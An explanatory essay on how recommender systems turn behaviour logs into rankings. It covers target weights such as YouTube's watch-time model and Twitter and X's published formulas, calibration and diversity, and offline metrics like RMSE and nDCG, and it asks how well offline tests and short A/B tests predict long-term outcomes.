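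It also applies when the system itself produced the pattern. Hildebrandt describes a model built to predict deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The data were accurate, but those patients had survived because hospitals treated them as high-risk and watched them closely. A doctor who sent such patients home because of the model's rating would have denied them the care that had kept others alive. Similarly, if a video service plays the next episode automatically, its log will show one episode after another. A model will predict the next episode very well, but that won't show whether viewers would have asked for it.

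New interests are harder to predict than repeated ones. *GemiRec* measured how well models could find the items that users went on to choose from categories absent from their histories, and earlier multi-interest models did poorly. Its own model has a separate task of predicting the user's next interest before it looks for items. It found more of these items than the models it was compared with, so the problem is partly one of design. The separate task had to be added deliberately, because ordinary next-event training gives no special credit for finding new interests. Most of what people do next resembles what they did before, so a model can reduce its total penalty most easily by predicting the repeats correctly.

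Large sequence models remove some assumptions. They don't need a similarity formula, a fixed number of interests or the rule that attractions add up. With enough data, a model can learn that Dora watches horror only on Fridays without a designer specifying that pattern. But more capacity only makes the model better at predicting what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a perfect description of what someone does is compatible with any account of what she wants. The assumptions that link Dora's behavior to her wants now lie mainly in the training objective. Designers decide which events belong in the sequence, whether a glance counts as much as a purchase, and whether to recommend the most probable event. They may then adjust the model with reward scores, which have their own weights.

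Designers can easily overlook the decision of whether to record when a session ends. Suppose Dora watches three videos, puts her phone down and comes back the next evening to watch a fourth. If the sequence contains only videos, the fourth comes right after the third, and the model gets no example in which the right prediction was that she would stop. A designer can add an event that marks the end of a session, but must then decide how many minutes of inactivity count as an ending and what the system should do when it predicts one.

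## Targets: what is predicted and how predictions are weighted

A model can estimate the chance of every kind of event in its log, but ranking items in a feed requires a single score for each one. To turn a purpose such as "show people videos they will value" into that score, designers use either a single target variable or a formula that combines several.

### Three videos, three winners

In this hypothetical example, a system has to pick one of three videos for a viewer. Video A has a sensational title but little substance, video B explains how to fix a dripping tap, and video C is a long interview.

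| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Minutes watched after a click | 0.4 | 6 | 15 |
| Expected minutes per showing | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Viewers who call it "worth my time" after watching | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The third row is the first multiplied by the second. Video A ranks first on clicks, C on expected minutes, and B in the survey. Even if every figure in the table is exactly right, a different video ranks first on each target, so better predictions would not help the designers decide.

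Designers who choose the survey still have to decide whom to count. The percentages cover only people who watched. If the system shows each video to 100 people, 15 of them will watch A and call it worth their time, compared with 16 for B and 6 for C. B's lead is small because A attracts many more viewers. If the designers also subtract a point for every disappointed viewer, A falls from a close second to a distant last, with 15 − 35 = −20, compared with 16 − 4 = 12 for B and 6 − 4 = 2 for C.

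Suppose the platform has no survey and combines the other two predictions instead:

score = chance of a click + *k* × expected minutes

The constant *k* sets how much a minute is worth in clicks.

| *k* | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.32 | 0.564 | 0.584 | 0.580 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A ranks first when *k* is below 0.30, C ranks first when *k* is above about 0.33, and B, the video viewers rate most highly, ranks first only in the narrow range between. A team couldn't find that range from clicks or minutes watched. It would have to ask viewers, and the range would change with a different set of videos.

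### Predicting minutes with a click model

In 2016, YouTube's engineers published a method for ranking videos by expected watch time. It used weighted logistic regression, a small change to the standard method of predicting a yes-or-no event.

Ordinary logistic regression computes a number *z* from facts about the viewer and the video, then converts it into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), so the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^*z*. Every showing counts once in training. In the weighted version, a showing that led to a click counts in proportion to the time watched, while a showing without a click still counts once.

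Suppose the system shows a video *N* times, *K* people click, and together they watch for *T* minutes. Training looks for the *p* that minimises

−*T* ln *p* − (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)

The minimum occurs where *T*/*p* = (*N* − *K*)/(1 − *p*), which gives

odds = *T*/(*N* − *K*) = expected minutes per showing / (1 − click rate)

If few people click, the denominator is close to 1, so the odds are close to the expected minutes. The system can therefore use *e^z* as a forecast of each video's watch time, although *p* no longer means the chance of a click.

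After 1,000 showings of C, 100 clicks have produced 1,500 minutes and 900 people have not clicked. The odds are 1,500/900, or about 1.67, while the true figure is 1.5 minutes per showing. For B the odds are 1.5 and the true figure is 1.2, and for A they are 0.4 and 0.2. The odds rank the three videos correctly, but A's odds are twice the true figure because half of the people shown A click on it. A fourth video with A's click rate and two minutes per click would have odds of 2.0 and rank above C, although it brings in only one minute per showing. At a click rate of 2%, the error is about 2%. The approximation therefore suits a page from which people pick a few videos, but would be much less suitable for an app that starts each video automatically.

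Ranking by expected minutes also assumes that ten people who each watch for one minute are worth as much as one person who watches for ten. The research on duration bias found that this ranking also favours long videos.

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues described a later YouTube ranker that predicted several responses at once. Partnership on AI summarises it as balancing "engagement objectives" with "user satisfaction objectives". In a multi-task model of this general kind, one network learns shared information about viewers and videos and has a separate output for each response. One output can supply the predicted survey answers that platforms add to their scores.

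The added prediction also needs a weight, and its size depends on exactly what the model predicts. Suppose the platform in the invented example keeps *k* at 0.20, so that A leads B by 0.10, and adds *m* times the predicted survey result. If the model predicts the share of watchers who will be satisfied, B gains 0.5*m* on A and takes the lead once *m* passes 0.2. If it predicts satisfied viewers per showing, B gains only 0.01*m* and needs an *m* above 10, which is fifty times as large, even though the survey and the viewers are the same.

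### Twitter's weights in 2023 and X's in 2026

Outsiders can study the real weights behind the feed code that Twitter released in March 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a walkthrough of the release, found that the weights default to 0.0 in the main code and that the real values come from a separate repository. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that Twitter stored the weighting formula separately because it needed frequent adjustment. He considered the formula the most important part of the release and the first that a major social media platform had published.

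The positive 2023 weights below come from the software vendor PostEverywhere's copy of Twitter's table, and the negative ones come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The weights in the last column come from Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), which reports them for the code that X released on 13 August 2026.

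| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then responds to | 75 | not listed |
| Following the author | not listed | 4 |
| Sharing by private message | not listed | 5 |
| Copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| Negative feedback in general | −74 | not listed |
| "Not interested" | not listed | −43.2 |
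| Blocking the author | not listed | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | not listed | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Going by the figures CSMaP reported, a reply was worth 54 likes in the first version of the 2023 table. It was worth 27 likes in this version and 10 in August 2026. Twitter had already changed the file once by the time Narayanan wrote about it.

Each weight in the table multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of times people have taken it, so the weights alone do not show how much X cares about each action. After the August release, people compared the weights for a report and a like (234 and 0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to correct this, Antipov writes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so with average probabilities the report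 term subtracts less than 468/1,000, or 47%, of what the like term adds.

Each weight mixes a judgement about how much an action matters with a correction for how rare it is. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link. The like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the copied link adds 0.020, even though the copied link's weight is forty times as large. Someone who knows the weights but not the usual probabilities can't tell which action has more influence on the feed.

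*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, where X had listed fifteen in May. The model now predicts how many seconds a viewer will spend on a post as well as whether she will dwell on it. The yes-or-no prediction has a weight of zero. Each predicted second has a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. The 2023 formula also rewarded time spent, giving 10 points for opening a conversation and staying for two minutes. Narayanan was therefore a little generous in praising it for apparently leaving out such signals, which he distrusted because people slow down to look at trashy posts they would never choose to share.

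Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on 18 August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait in people's feeds, because angry replies led the system to show them more of the same. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), he said that X had responded by giving the predictor a "15x boost" on friends' posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a smaller, fourfold increase in the code, where X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other. A friend's post gains little from this unless the model predicts that the viewer will reply. A predicted reply can evidently reflect either a quarrel or a friendship, and X uses the relationship between the two people to guess which.

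X has continued to adjust the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, describes a release from after 24 November 2026, which he read with the help of the AI model Claude. The weight for "not interested" had moved in steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and a like now counted 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order unchanged. "Not interested" weighed as much as 86.4 likes in August and 78.7 in the newer release, so it had lost influence relative to a like even though its own weight was larger in magnitude.

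The newer code also contains labels for posts that press people to reply, share or click. If a post has the label for replies, the system is meant to ignore its predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this was running, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code.

In January 2026 Musk promised monthly releases, PPC Land reports, but the notes X published in May still gave the formula without its weights. The August release added the weights and the code for training the model. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because publishing those systems might help people evade them. Twitter also withheld its trained models and user data in 2023, which Narayanan accepts was necessary for privacy. Without them,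 nobody outside the company could work out why a given person saw a given post.

Scores are also a poor guide to reach. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of between two and four. Narayanan points out that this could have multiplied the posts' reach by less than two or more than four, depending on the post, the user and how people reacted to what they saw.

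### Choosing weights by value, noise and strategy

Employees usually set the weights by hand, relying on live experiments, user surveys and their own judgement, because testing every combination would be impractical. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) note that there had been little formal research on this choice despite its large effects, and they propose a theory of it. They cite as typical of the industry a leaked TikTok formula that adds weighted predictions of a like, a comment, a play and the playing time.

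Their model has one user and two producers, each with one item. One item is worth more to the user on reflection. For each behaviour, such as clicking or liking, the system makes a prediction about each item:

prediction = true value + bias + noise + producer's effort

Bias is anything besides value that makes people act, such as curiosity about a lurid headline. Noise is the error caused by learning from limited data. Effort is whatever a producer does to raise the behaviour without improving the item.

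A behaviour is value-faithful to the extent that people do it more for the better item than for the worse one. Likes are more faithful than clicks in this sense, because people click on plenty of things that turn out to be bad. It would seem natural to give the most faithful behaviour the most weight. Milli and colleagues prove instead that the user is best off when

weight of a behaviour ∝ value-faithfulness / variance of its predictions

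Suppose a survey answer has a faithfulness of 0.5, but so few people answer that the predictions have a variance of 0.25. Clicks have a faithfulness of only 0.1, but they are so plentiful that the variance is 0.01. The rule gives the survey a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2 and clicks a weight of 0.1/0.01 = 10. With these weights, the system ranks the better item first 84% of the time. This falls to 77% if it weights them by faithfulness alone, five to one in favour of the survey, and to 76% if it uses either signal alone.

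This gives designers a defensible reason to rely on clicks even if they consider them a poor signal. It also explains why Netflix shifted from ratings to viewing data, a change Milli and colleagues attribute to viewing data being more plentiful. But the formula only covers random error. If clicks favoured the worse item, more data would make the system choose that item more reliably. Milli and colleagues would then count not clicking as the behaviour, but designers would have to know that clicks favoured the worse item.

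Producers respond to the weights by putting effort into manipulating the behaviours being weighted. In the model, a producer's utility falls with the square of this effort, and falls faster for behaviours that are harder to manipulate. The two producers face the same trade-off and compete for the same top position, so they make the same effort and the order of their items does not change. The user loses nothing, but both producers waste their effort. The best weights for users therefore do not depend on how easy a behaviour is to manipulate, whereas the best weights for producers are higher for behaviours that are harder to manipulate.

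Producers have the most reason to manipulate a ranking when its predictions are neither very noisy nor very accurate. Very noisy predictions make the ranking close to random, so there is little point in trying to influence it, while with very accurate predictions the better item wins by too much for a little effort to matter.

The conclusion that manipulation leaves users unharmed is the weakest part of the theory. It depends on both producers being equally good at manipulation, and on the item keeping its value whatever they do to it. If only one of two news sites is willing to write misleading headlines, their efforts no longer cancel out. A reader who clicks on such a headline also loses something, even if the article itself is no worse.

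Milli and colleagues used data on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook to test the part of the theory that concerns users. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed one unit of value, and valued each of the other five reactions by its correlation with "love". For each month of 2017, they calculated weights and used them to rank the following month's most viewed links. The faithfulness-only weights favoured "love" and "like", while the weights that also allowed for noise favoured "love" and "wow". The latter produced more total value, fewer links that fact-checkers had rated false and more links to sites that experts rated highly. They also did better than the weights that Facebook used at the time, according to leaked documents, which counted each emoji reaction as five likes.

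The gain in value partly reflects how value was defined, since people can love a false story. The results for fact-checks and site quality are stronger evidence because Milli and colleagues used neither to set the weights. But no Facebook user saw these rankings. The test reordered past links that had already collected their reactions, used the same predictions for everyone, and did not account for how publishers might respond.

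Under this theory, the hard question becomes how to measure faithfulness. A designer can't tell how faithful a click is without already knowing which item the user values more, and pressing a "love" button is also only a proxy for that value. Milli and colleagues suggest that platforms could use surveys instead, which are probably a better reference point but still a proxy.

### What a weighted sum assumes

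A weighted sum lets more of one good make up for less of another at a fixed rate. With *k* at 0.32, one expected minute counts as much as 32 percentage points of click probability. The fifteenth minute of C counts as much as the first, though a viewer may well have got what she wanted from an interview by the tenth.

Designers can keep the formula but make the rate depend on viewing time. If they credit at most ten minutes of any viewing, C's expected credited minutes fall from 1.5 to 1.0, while B's stay at 1.2. B then ranks first for every *k* above 0.30 instead of only within a narrow range. The ten-minute cap is another judgement about what people want, and it would be a bad one for concerts.

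A weighted sum also rules out some compromises. If people watched B for 5.8 minutes instead of 6, its expected minutes would be 1.16, and no value of *k* would put it first, even though it would still have twice as many clicks as C and nearly six times as many minutes as A. A would rank first for *k* up to about 0.31, and C for higher values. Plotted by clicks and minutes, B would lie just inside the line from A to C, and a weighted sum can only pick items on the outside, as with the pins and the rubber band in Dean and colleagues' work.

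Constraints avoid this problem. Designers could tell the system to choose the video with the most expected minutes among those that at least 70% of watchers call worth their time. This rule picks B at either 6 or 5.8 minutes, and no number of minutes can make up for a video falling below 70%. But designers must now choose the threshold, and that choice can change the result. At 55%, C would qualify and win. Any threshold also excludes a video that misses it by one point, just as it excludes one that misses by far more.

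X uses several rules of this kind around its weighted sum. One is the filter for blocked authors, which no score can outweigh. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that when a post has more negative points than positive ones, the system squeezes its score into a tiny band just above zero, so that it ranks below every post whose total is not negative. Within a single post, however, X still weighs positive points against negative ones, so a high enough chance of a reply can outweigh some chance of a report.

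Most formulas also apply the same weights to everybody. Two people rarely get the same feed because the predictions are personal, but if their predictions are the same, the formula ranks the items in the same order for both. Suppose one viewer has ten minutes before her bus and another has a free evening, and the model makes the same predictions for both about A, B and C. At *k* = 0.32 both get the tap video, although the second viewer might have preferred the interview.

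Personalised weights would let *k* differ between them. X does this to a limited extent by giving extra points for a reply when the reader and the post's author follow each other. The August code also includes a setting for new users, off by default, that multiplies the scores of posts from accounts they don't follow by 0.00001, which effectively hides those posts.

It is harder to know what each person's weights should be. If a platform infers them from behaviour, it will give a higher *k* to someone who watches for hours, whether she wanted to keep watching or couldn't stop. If it asks people to set them, most won't. People who run recommenders said at Partnership on AI's workshop that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust a control.

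A learned reward model replaces the hand-set formula. The platform asks a sample of viewers whether a video was worth their time, trains a model to predict their answers from everything it logs, and ranks videos by the predictions. Such a model could learn that fifteen minutes of watching is a stronger sign of value for an interview than for a compilation of accidents, or that viewers who leave a repair guide quickly have often found what they needed. Nobody has to set how much each signal counts, and the weights can vary by video and by person.

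Milli and colleagues describe earlier systems that infer value from behaviour in this way, including one for Twitter, and give two reasons why simple weights remain common. A person can read a weight and change it deliberately, and employees may predict how producers will respond to a change better than a model trained only on past data. Because so few viewers answer surveys, a reward model also has to generalise far beyond the answers it is trained on. Its rewards depend on the wording of the survey question too. "Was this worth your time?" and "Did you enjoy this?" would probably produce different rewards for the tap video.

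Even if a recommender had a perfect reward for each person, its designers would still have to decide how to weigh one person's gains against another's. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, imagine a recommender that knows exactly how much every user would gain from every item and maximises the total. They call this goal "inherently utilitarian", because it takes no account of how the gains are distributed. Platforms do something similar when they choose weights by the average result of an experiment. Suppose a new *k* gives 90 out of 100 users one more point of value each and takes 5 points from each of the other ten. The average rises by 0.4, so the platform adopts the change, although ten users each lose five times as much as any other user gains.

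Boutilier and colleagues add that users get value from their use of the system over time, not from any single item. If the invented platform had three good videos about dripping taps and scored each separately, as X does with posts, all three could score highly for a viewer who needs only one.

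## Ranked lists and test metrics: what counts as a good recommendation

Sorting by individual scores can give a viewer three videos about the same dripping tap, because it treats each item's value as independent of the rest of the list. Designers who drop that assumption have to define what makes a whole list good. They also need a way to test whether one system produces better lists than another.

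### When one item changes the worth of another

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, start from the fact that people use only a few of the items on a list. In their model, a user wants only one type of item on a given occasion. The system knows how likely she is to want each type, but not how much she will like any particular item. Sorting by individual scores would be correct if she could use every item, because the list would then be worth the sum of its items' expected values. But if she can use only one, the list is worth as much as its best item.

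They borrow an example from the Netflix researcher Harald Steck, in which a viewer watches romances 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. Assume that a film of the genre she wants tonight is worth 1 to her on average, with a few worth much more (an exponential distribution), and that the other genre is worth nothing. For a list of ten films, this gives:

| List | Sum of expected values | Expected value of the best film |
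|---|---|---|
| 10 romances | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 7 romances, 3 action films | 5.8 | 2.37 |

Sorting by score produces a list of ten romances. A viewer who will watch only one film is better off with a mix of romances and action films, because the last few romances add little and the action films give her something to watch on evenings when she wants action.

Peng and colleagues prove that on long lists, with values like these, the best mixture matches her 70/30 habits. Other assumptions lead to other mixtures. Suppose each film either satisfies her or doesn't, and that she likes half of all romances when she wants a romance, but only one action film in ten when she wants action. The best list of twenty then has 6 romances and 14 action films, although she usually wants a romance. Supermarkets similarly give ice cream far more space than milk, although more customers buy milk.

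The model leaves out people who want two things at once, and people who enjoy variety. There is some evidence that variety helps. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which YouTube diversified its home page recommendations. More users watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months.

Steck's own remedy was calibration, a rule that makes the mix of genres on the list match the mix in the user's history. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of the research that followed, describes it as a step that designers add after the model has scored the items. *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) sets out the calculation. If *P* is a genre's share of the history and *Q* its share of the list, the usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

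divergence = Σ *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*)

For Steck's viewer, a list of nine romances and one action film has a divergence of 0.15, and a list of seven and three has a divergence of 0. In simplified form, the system then looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × divergence

With λ at 0, only relevance counts. A higher λ brings the list closer to the viewer's past proportions.

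Calibration therefore assumes that the past proportions are the right ones. Any space given to a genre the user has never watched raises the divergence, so the rule works against new interests. It also preserves mistakes in the history, because a calibrated list would keep reserving space for passing interests and for topics the user viewed without any personal interest. *CLEAR* (2026) tested a video recommender that shows users, in ordinary words, the interests it has inferred about them. When 393 users rated 7,261 of these interests, they accepted about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from videos they had viewed without any personal interest, and 29% were passing interests.

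### Responses the interface makes possible

A user can respond only to what the screen shows. If the film she would most like is ranked eighth and the page displays five, she may click on her second choice, and the log will record that click as a preference. If the page had displayed ten films, the same user with the same taste would have produced a different log entry.

Scrolling feeds have the same limit, but the user sets it. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, describe a phone feed in which each item takes up most of the screen. If a user leaves after the fourth item, the system logs nothing about the fifth.

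Defaults determine what happens when the user does nothing. By default, Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. Viewers can turn this autoplay setting off only in a web browser, although most people in one study usually watched on a television. That study, *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), recruited 76 regular viewers in the United States and had a randomly chosen half of them turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. It then compared everyone's viewing records with the previous six months. Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day, shortened sessions by 17 minutes, and added about 24 seconds between programmes.

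Nothing suggests that these viewers' tastes changed along with the setting. But a recommender that treats viewing as preference, as Hu and colleagues' television model did, would have recorded more preference from the group with autoplay.

The experiment doesn't show that the extra 21 minutes were unwelcome. Before it began, participants generally felt in control of their time on Netflix, and they disagreed about whether autoplay's effects outweighed its convenience. Knowing which setting they had may also have made some of them watch more deliberately. However, Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular users for *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus* and concluded that the platform's features encouraged people to watch more than they had planned, including things they might not otherwise have watched.

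Analysts can remove some of this effect. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment at Netflix. It measures people's reliance on recommendations using only the first play of each session, which excludes episodes that continued from the previous one.

### Three ways to score a model

Engineers usually test a new model offline before any user sees it. They hide part of the log, train the model on the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden part. For star ratings, the traditional measure is root-mean-square error:

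RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Netflix used root mean squared error (RMSE) to judge the Netflix Prize, a contest it launched in 2006. The winners, in 2009, had reduced the error on hidden ratings from about 0.95 stars to about 0.86. RMSE counts a half-star error the same whether the film is near the top of the list or one the system would never recommend. It also treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five.

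A model can predict ratings with a small error and still rank items in the wrong order. Suppose a viewer's true ratings for two films are 4.0 and 3.9. Model 1 predicts 3.9 and 4.0, so its RMSE is only 0.1, but it ranks the films in the wrong order. Model 2 predicts 3.0 and 2.9, so its RMSE is 1.0, but its order is right. If a page had room for one film, only model 2 would show the one the viewer rates higher.

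Model 1's mistake leaves the viewer only a tenth of a star worse off, though. If the site also displays its predictions, model 2 may do more harm, because a viewer who sees "3.0 stars" may skip two films she would have enjoyed. Which model is better depends on whether the site uses the predictions to sort films or to describe them.

Ranking metrics ignore the predicted ratings and look only at the order. Recall at *k* is the share of a user's hidden liked items that appear in the top *k*:

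recall at *k* = liked items in the top *k* / all hidden liked items

If four liked films are hidden and two of them appear in the top ten, recall at 10 is 0.5. The measure assumes that the user looks at all *k* places and no further, and that their order doesn't matter to her. It also gives no credit for a film she would love but has not yet found. In the two-film example, if only ratings of 4.0 or more count as liked, recall at 1 is 0 for model 1 and 1 for model 2, even though model 1 has a much lower RMSE.

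The choice of *k* can also change which system scores higher. *CLEAR* compared two programs that list a user's interests, using F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the listed interests that are correct). On the first ten interests, a small specialised model scored 0.397 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.363. On the full lists, Gemini scored higher, with 0.705 to the smaller model's 0.549.

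Discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, takes account of order by giving less credit to items lower down:

DCG = Σ (relevance of the item in place *i*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) counts a liked item as 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third, then adds up these values. Normalised DCG (nDCG) divides that total by the highest total possible for that user. If a user has two hidden liked films and the model ranks them second and third, DCG is 1.13, the highest possible DCG is 1.63, and nDCG is 0.69.

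Jeunen and colleagues derive the assumptions needed for DCG to predict the result of a live test. A user's chance of viewing an item must depend only on its place in the list, and her response to it must not depend on the other items. The viewer who stops scrolling once her tap is fixed breaks the first condition, and her loss of interest in a second tap video breaks the second. The old system must also have given some exposure to every item the new one would recommend.

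They also prove that normalising can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose Ana has one liked film in the hidden data and Bea has three. Model 1 puts Ana's film first in her list, but Bea's list includes only one of her films, in second place. Model 2 puts Ana's film third and two of Bea's first and second. Model 2 has the higher average DCG (1.07 to 0.82), but model 1 has the higher average nDCG (0.65 to 0.63). Normalising gives Ana and Bea equal weight, whereas plain DCG gives more weight to people with more liked items. On a large live platform, a version of DCG that corrected for exposure followed the online results closely over time, but the normalised version did not.

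### Whether offline tests agree

A hidden click can confirm a recommendation, but a missing one proves little, because the user may never have seen the item. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, tested how much this matters. They ranked 45 models by the usual kind of offline test on sparse logs, then ranked them again using much fuller feedback, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

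τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

The film comparison used 32 million MovieLens ratings and fuller feedback from 51 active members, who had said how interested they were in watching films recommended by several different systems. The best of the usual tests matched the members' feedback on which models put very interesting films in the top ten with a τ of only 0.29, meaning that about 64 in every 100 pairs of models were in the same order. For the top hundred, the best τ was 0.43, or about 71 pairs. The model that came first on members' stated interest ranked no higher than 23rd on any of the usual tests.

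On short videos, the usual tests came closer to reversing the order. The KuaiRec data set, from Kuaishou, includes a block of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos in which nearly every user has a recorded response to every video. Against this block, every version of the usual test had a negative τ, from −0.17 to −0.59, regardless of the length of the list, the definition of a relevant item or the set of candidates.

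The study doesn't explain the reversal. The KuaiRec logs had lost their time order, and some models treated the share of a video watched as a star rating, which may have distorted their scores. The fuller feedback is also imperfect, because for films it records what 51 people expected to enjoy, and for videos it is again the share watched. But the disagreement between the two KuaiRec rankings is more striking because both used the same proxy.

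### Metrics that ignore dislikes

Recall and nDCG give no credit for either a disliked item or an unknown one. Kim, Hwang and Park (2026), in *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, argue that this hides a serious fault. They count each liked item as +1, each disliked item as −γ and each unknown item as 0. If the top ten includes two of a user's four liked films and two that she dislikes, ordinary recall is 0.5. With γ at 1, their signed recall is (2 − 2)/4, or 0.

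In a re-test of ten models on five data sets, six of the models had learned from dislikes as well as likes. On four of the data sets, these six were often close to chance at scoring a liked item above a disliked one. One of them, SIGformer, scored the liked item higher only 48.6% of the time on Amazon CD ratings, although it had the highest nDCG of the six.

Using signed scores changed which models ranked first. On the CD ratings, the model XSimGCL led on nDCG with 0.0886, but SiReN led on the signed version by 0.0526 to 0.0347. On a set of short videos, the model with the best nDCG, 0.0718, had a signed score of −0.0082, so the disliked videos in its top twenty outweighed the liked ones.

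In several of the models, the embeddings held some information about dislikes that the dot product did not use. Kim and colleagues trained SIGformer to predict dislikes separately and used those predictions to adjust its ranking. On the CD ratings, its signed score rose by 26%, while its ordinary nDCG fell by less than 2%.

These results depend on what counts as a dislike. For the rated products, Kim and colleagues counted every rating below four stars as a dislike, so a three-star CD counted even if the buyer found it pleasant. For videos, they inferred dislikes from clicks or the share of the video watched, so some dislikes may only reflect mild boredom. They scored only users with at least one liked and one disliked item in the test data. In the CD data, that was 29% of test users. Setting γ to 1 also assumes that one bad recommendation cancels one good one. They suggest a higher value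 for news feeds and a lower one where users want to explore. That is sensible, but the designer then has to decide how heavily to weigh annoyance. The argument against setting γ to 0 is much stronger than the argument for any particular alternative.

### Live tests and early signs of later results

In an online A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to a new version and others to the old one, then compares the two groups. Because users see and react to the new lists, the test avoids many of the problems of guessing their reactions from old logs. The company still has to choose an outcome to compare. The Netflix experiment on recommendation quality, for example, counted viewing hours, plays, days with at least one play and distinct titles.

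Another difficulty is that tests are short. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who reported that typical tests last between three days and three months, while companies care about results over quarters or years. A common task is to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users in six months. Statisticians use the term "surrogate" for an early measure that stands in for a later outcome.

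Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked one method against 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, which included 1,098 versions. They used each member's first 14 days to predict her daily average over 63 days:

predicted average = β₀ + β₁*Y*₁ + β₂*Y*₂ + … + β₁₄*Y*₁₄

Here *Y*₁ is the outcome on day 1, and the β's come from earlier data or a similar test. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average predictions. This works if behaviour in the first two weeks already reflects everything the change does to later behaviour.

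The two-week estimate led to the same launch decision as the full 63 days about 95% of the time. This figure overstates how well the estimate identifies versions worth launching, because most changes do not deserve a launch. The estimate identified 65% of the versions that the full test would have launched, and 79% of the versions it selected were right. Together, these percentages imply that about one version in ten deserved a launch, so a rule of never launching anything would agree with the full test about 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 versions, using the two-week estimate would lead to about 82 launches, of which 65 would be right, and would miss 35 other versions that deserved a launch.

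The method may still be worth using. None of the versions selected with it had a significantly negative effect over 63 days, and Netflix could use the time saved to run more tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more two-week tests would make up for the missed successes.

Workshop participants agreed that early and late effects are seldom opposite, but they named content quality as an exception. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually came back less often. In a short test that counted searches as engagement, that effort could have looked like success.

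Sixty-three days is also short, given that some platforms have run such tests for two years. Even a perfect forecast of viewing two years ahead would predict only a proxy for whatever the company hopes its members get from viewing.

### What a high score shows

Hildebrandt complains that developers present recommenders using performance metrics that obscure the underlying proxies. In her lecture *Sustainable Software* (Hildebrandt, 2023), she calls accuracy, precision and recall an "internal test" because they depend on assumptions built into the training data, the model and the feedback. She asks for external validation against real-world goals, but warns that real-world data are only a proxy for those goals.

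She is right about offline metrics. In the invented example of the three videos, a model that trains on clicks and predicts them perfectly will rank the sensational video A first and get a perfect score when tested on clicks withheld from training. It would get the same score even if everyone who watched A had regretted it.

Parajuli and colleagues' results suggest that a low score can also mislead, since the model that best matched members' stated interests did poorly on ordinary tests. Her criticism applies less to live tests, because users can react in ways that the old log did not contain, such as leaving. But a company that judges live tests by viewing hours is still checking one proxy against another.

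Much of the research states its proxies openly. Kim and colleagues, for example, say that they count a rating below four as a dislike, so anyone who reads their paper can object. The proxy becomes hidden later, when someone repeats the score without the definition.

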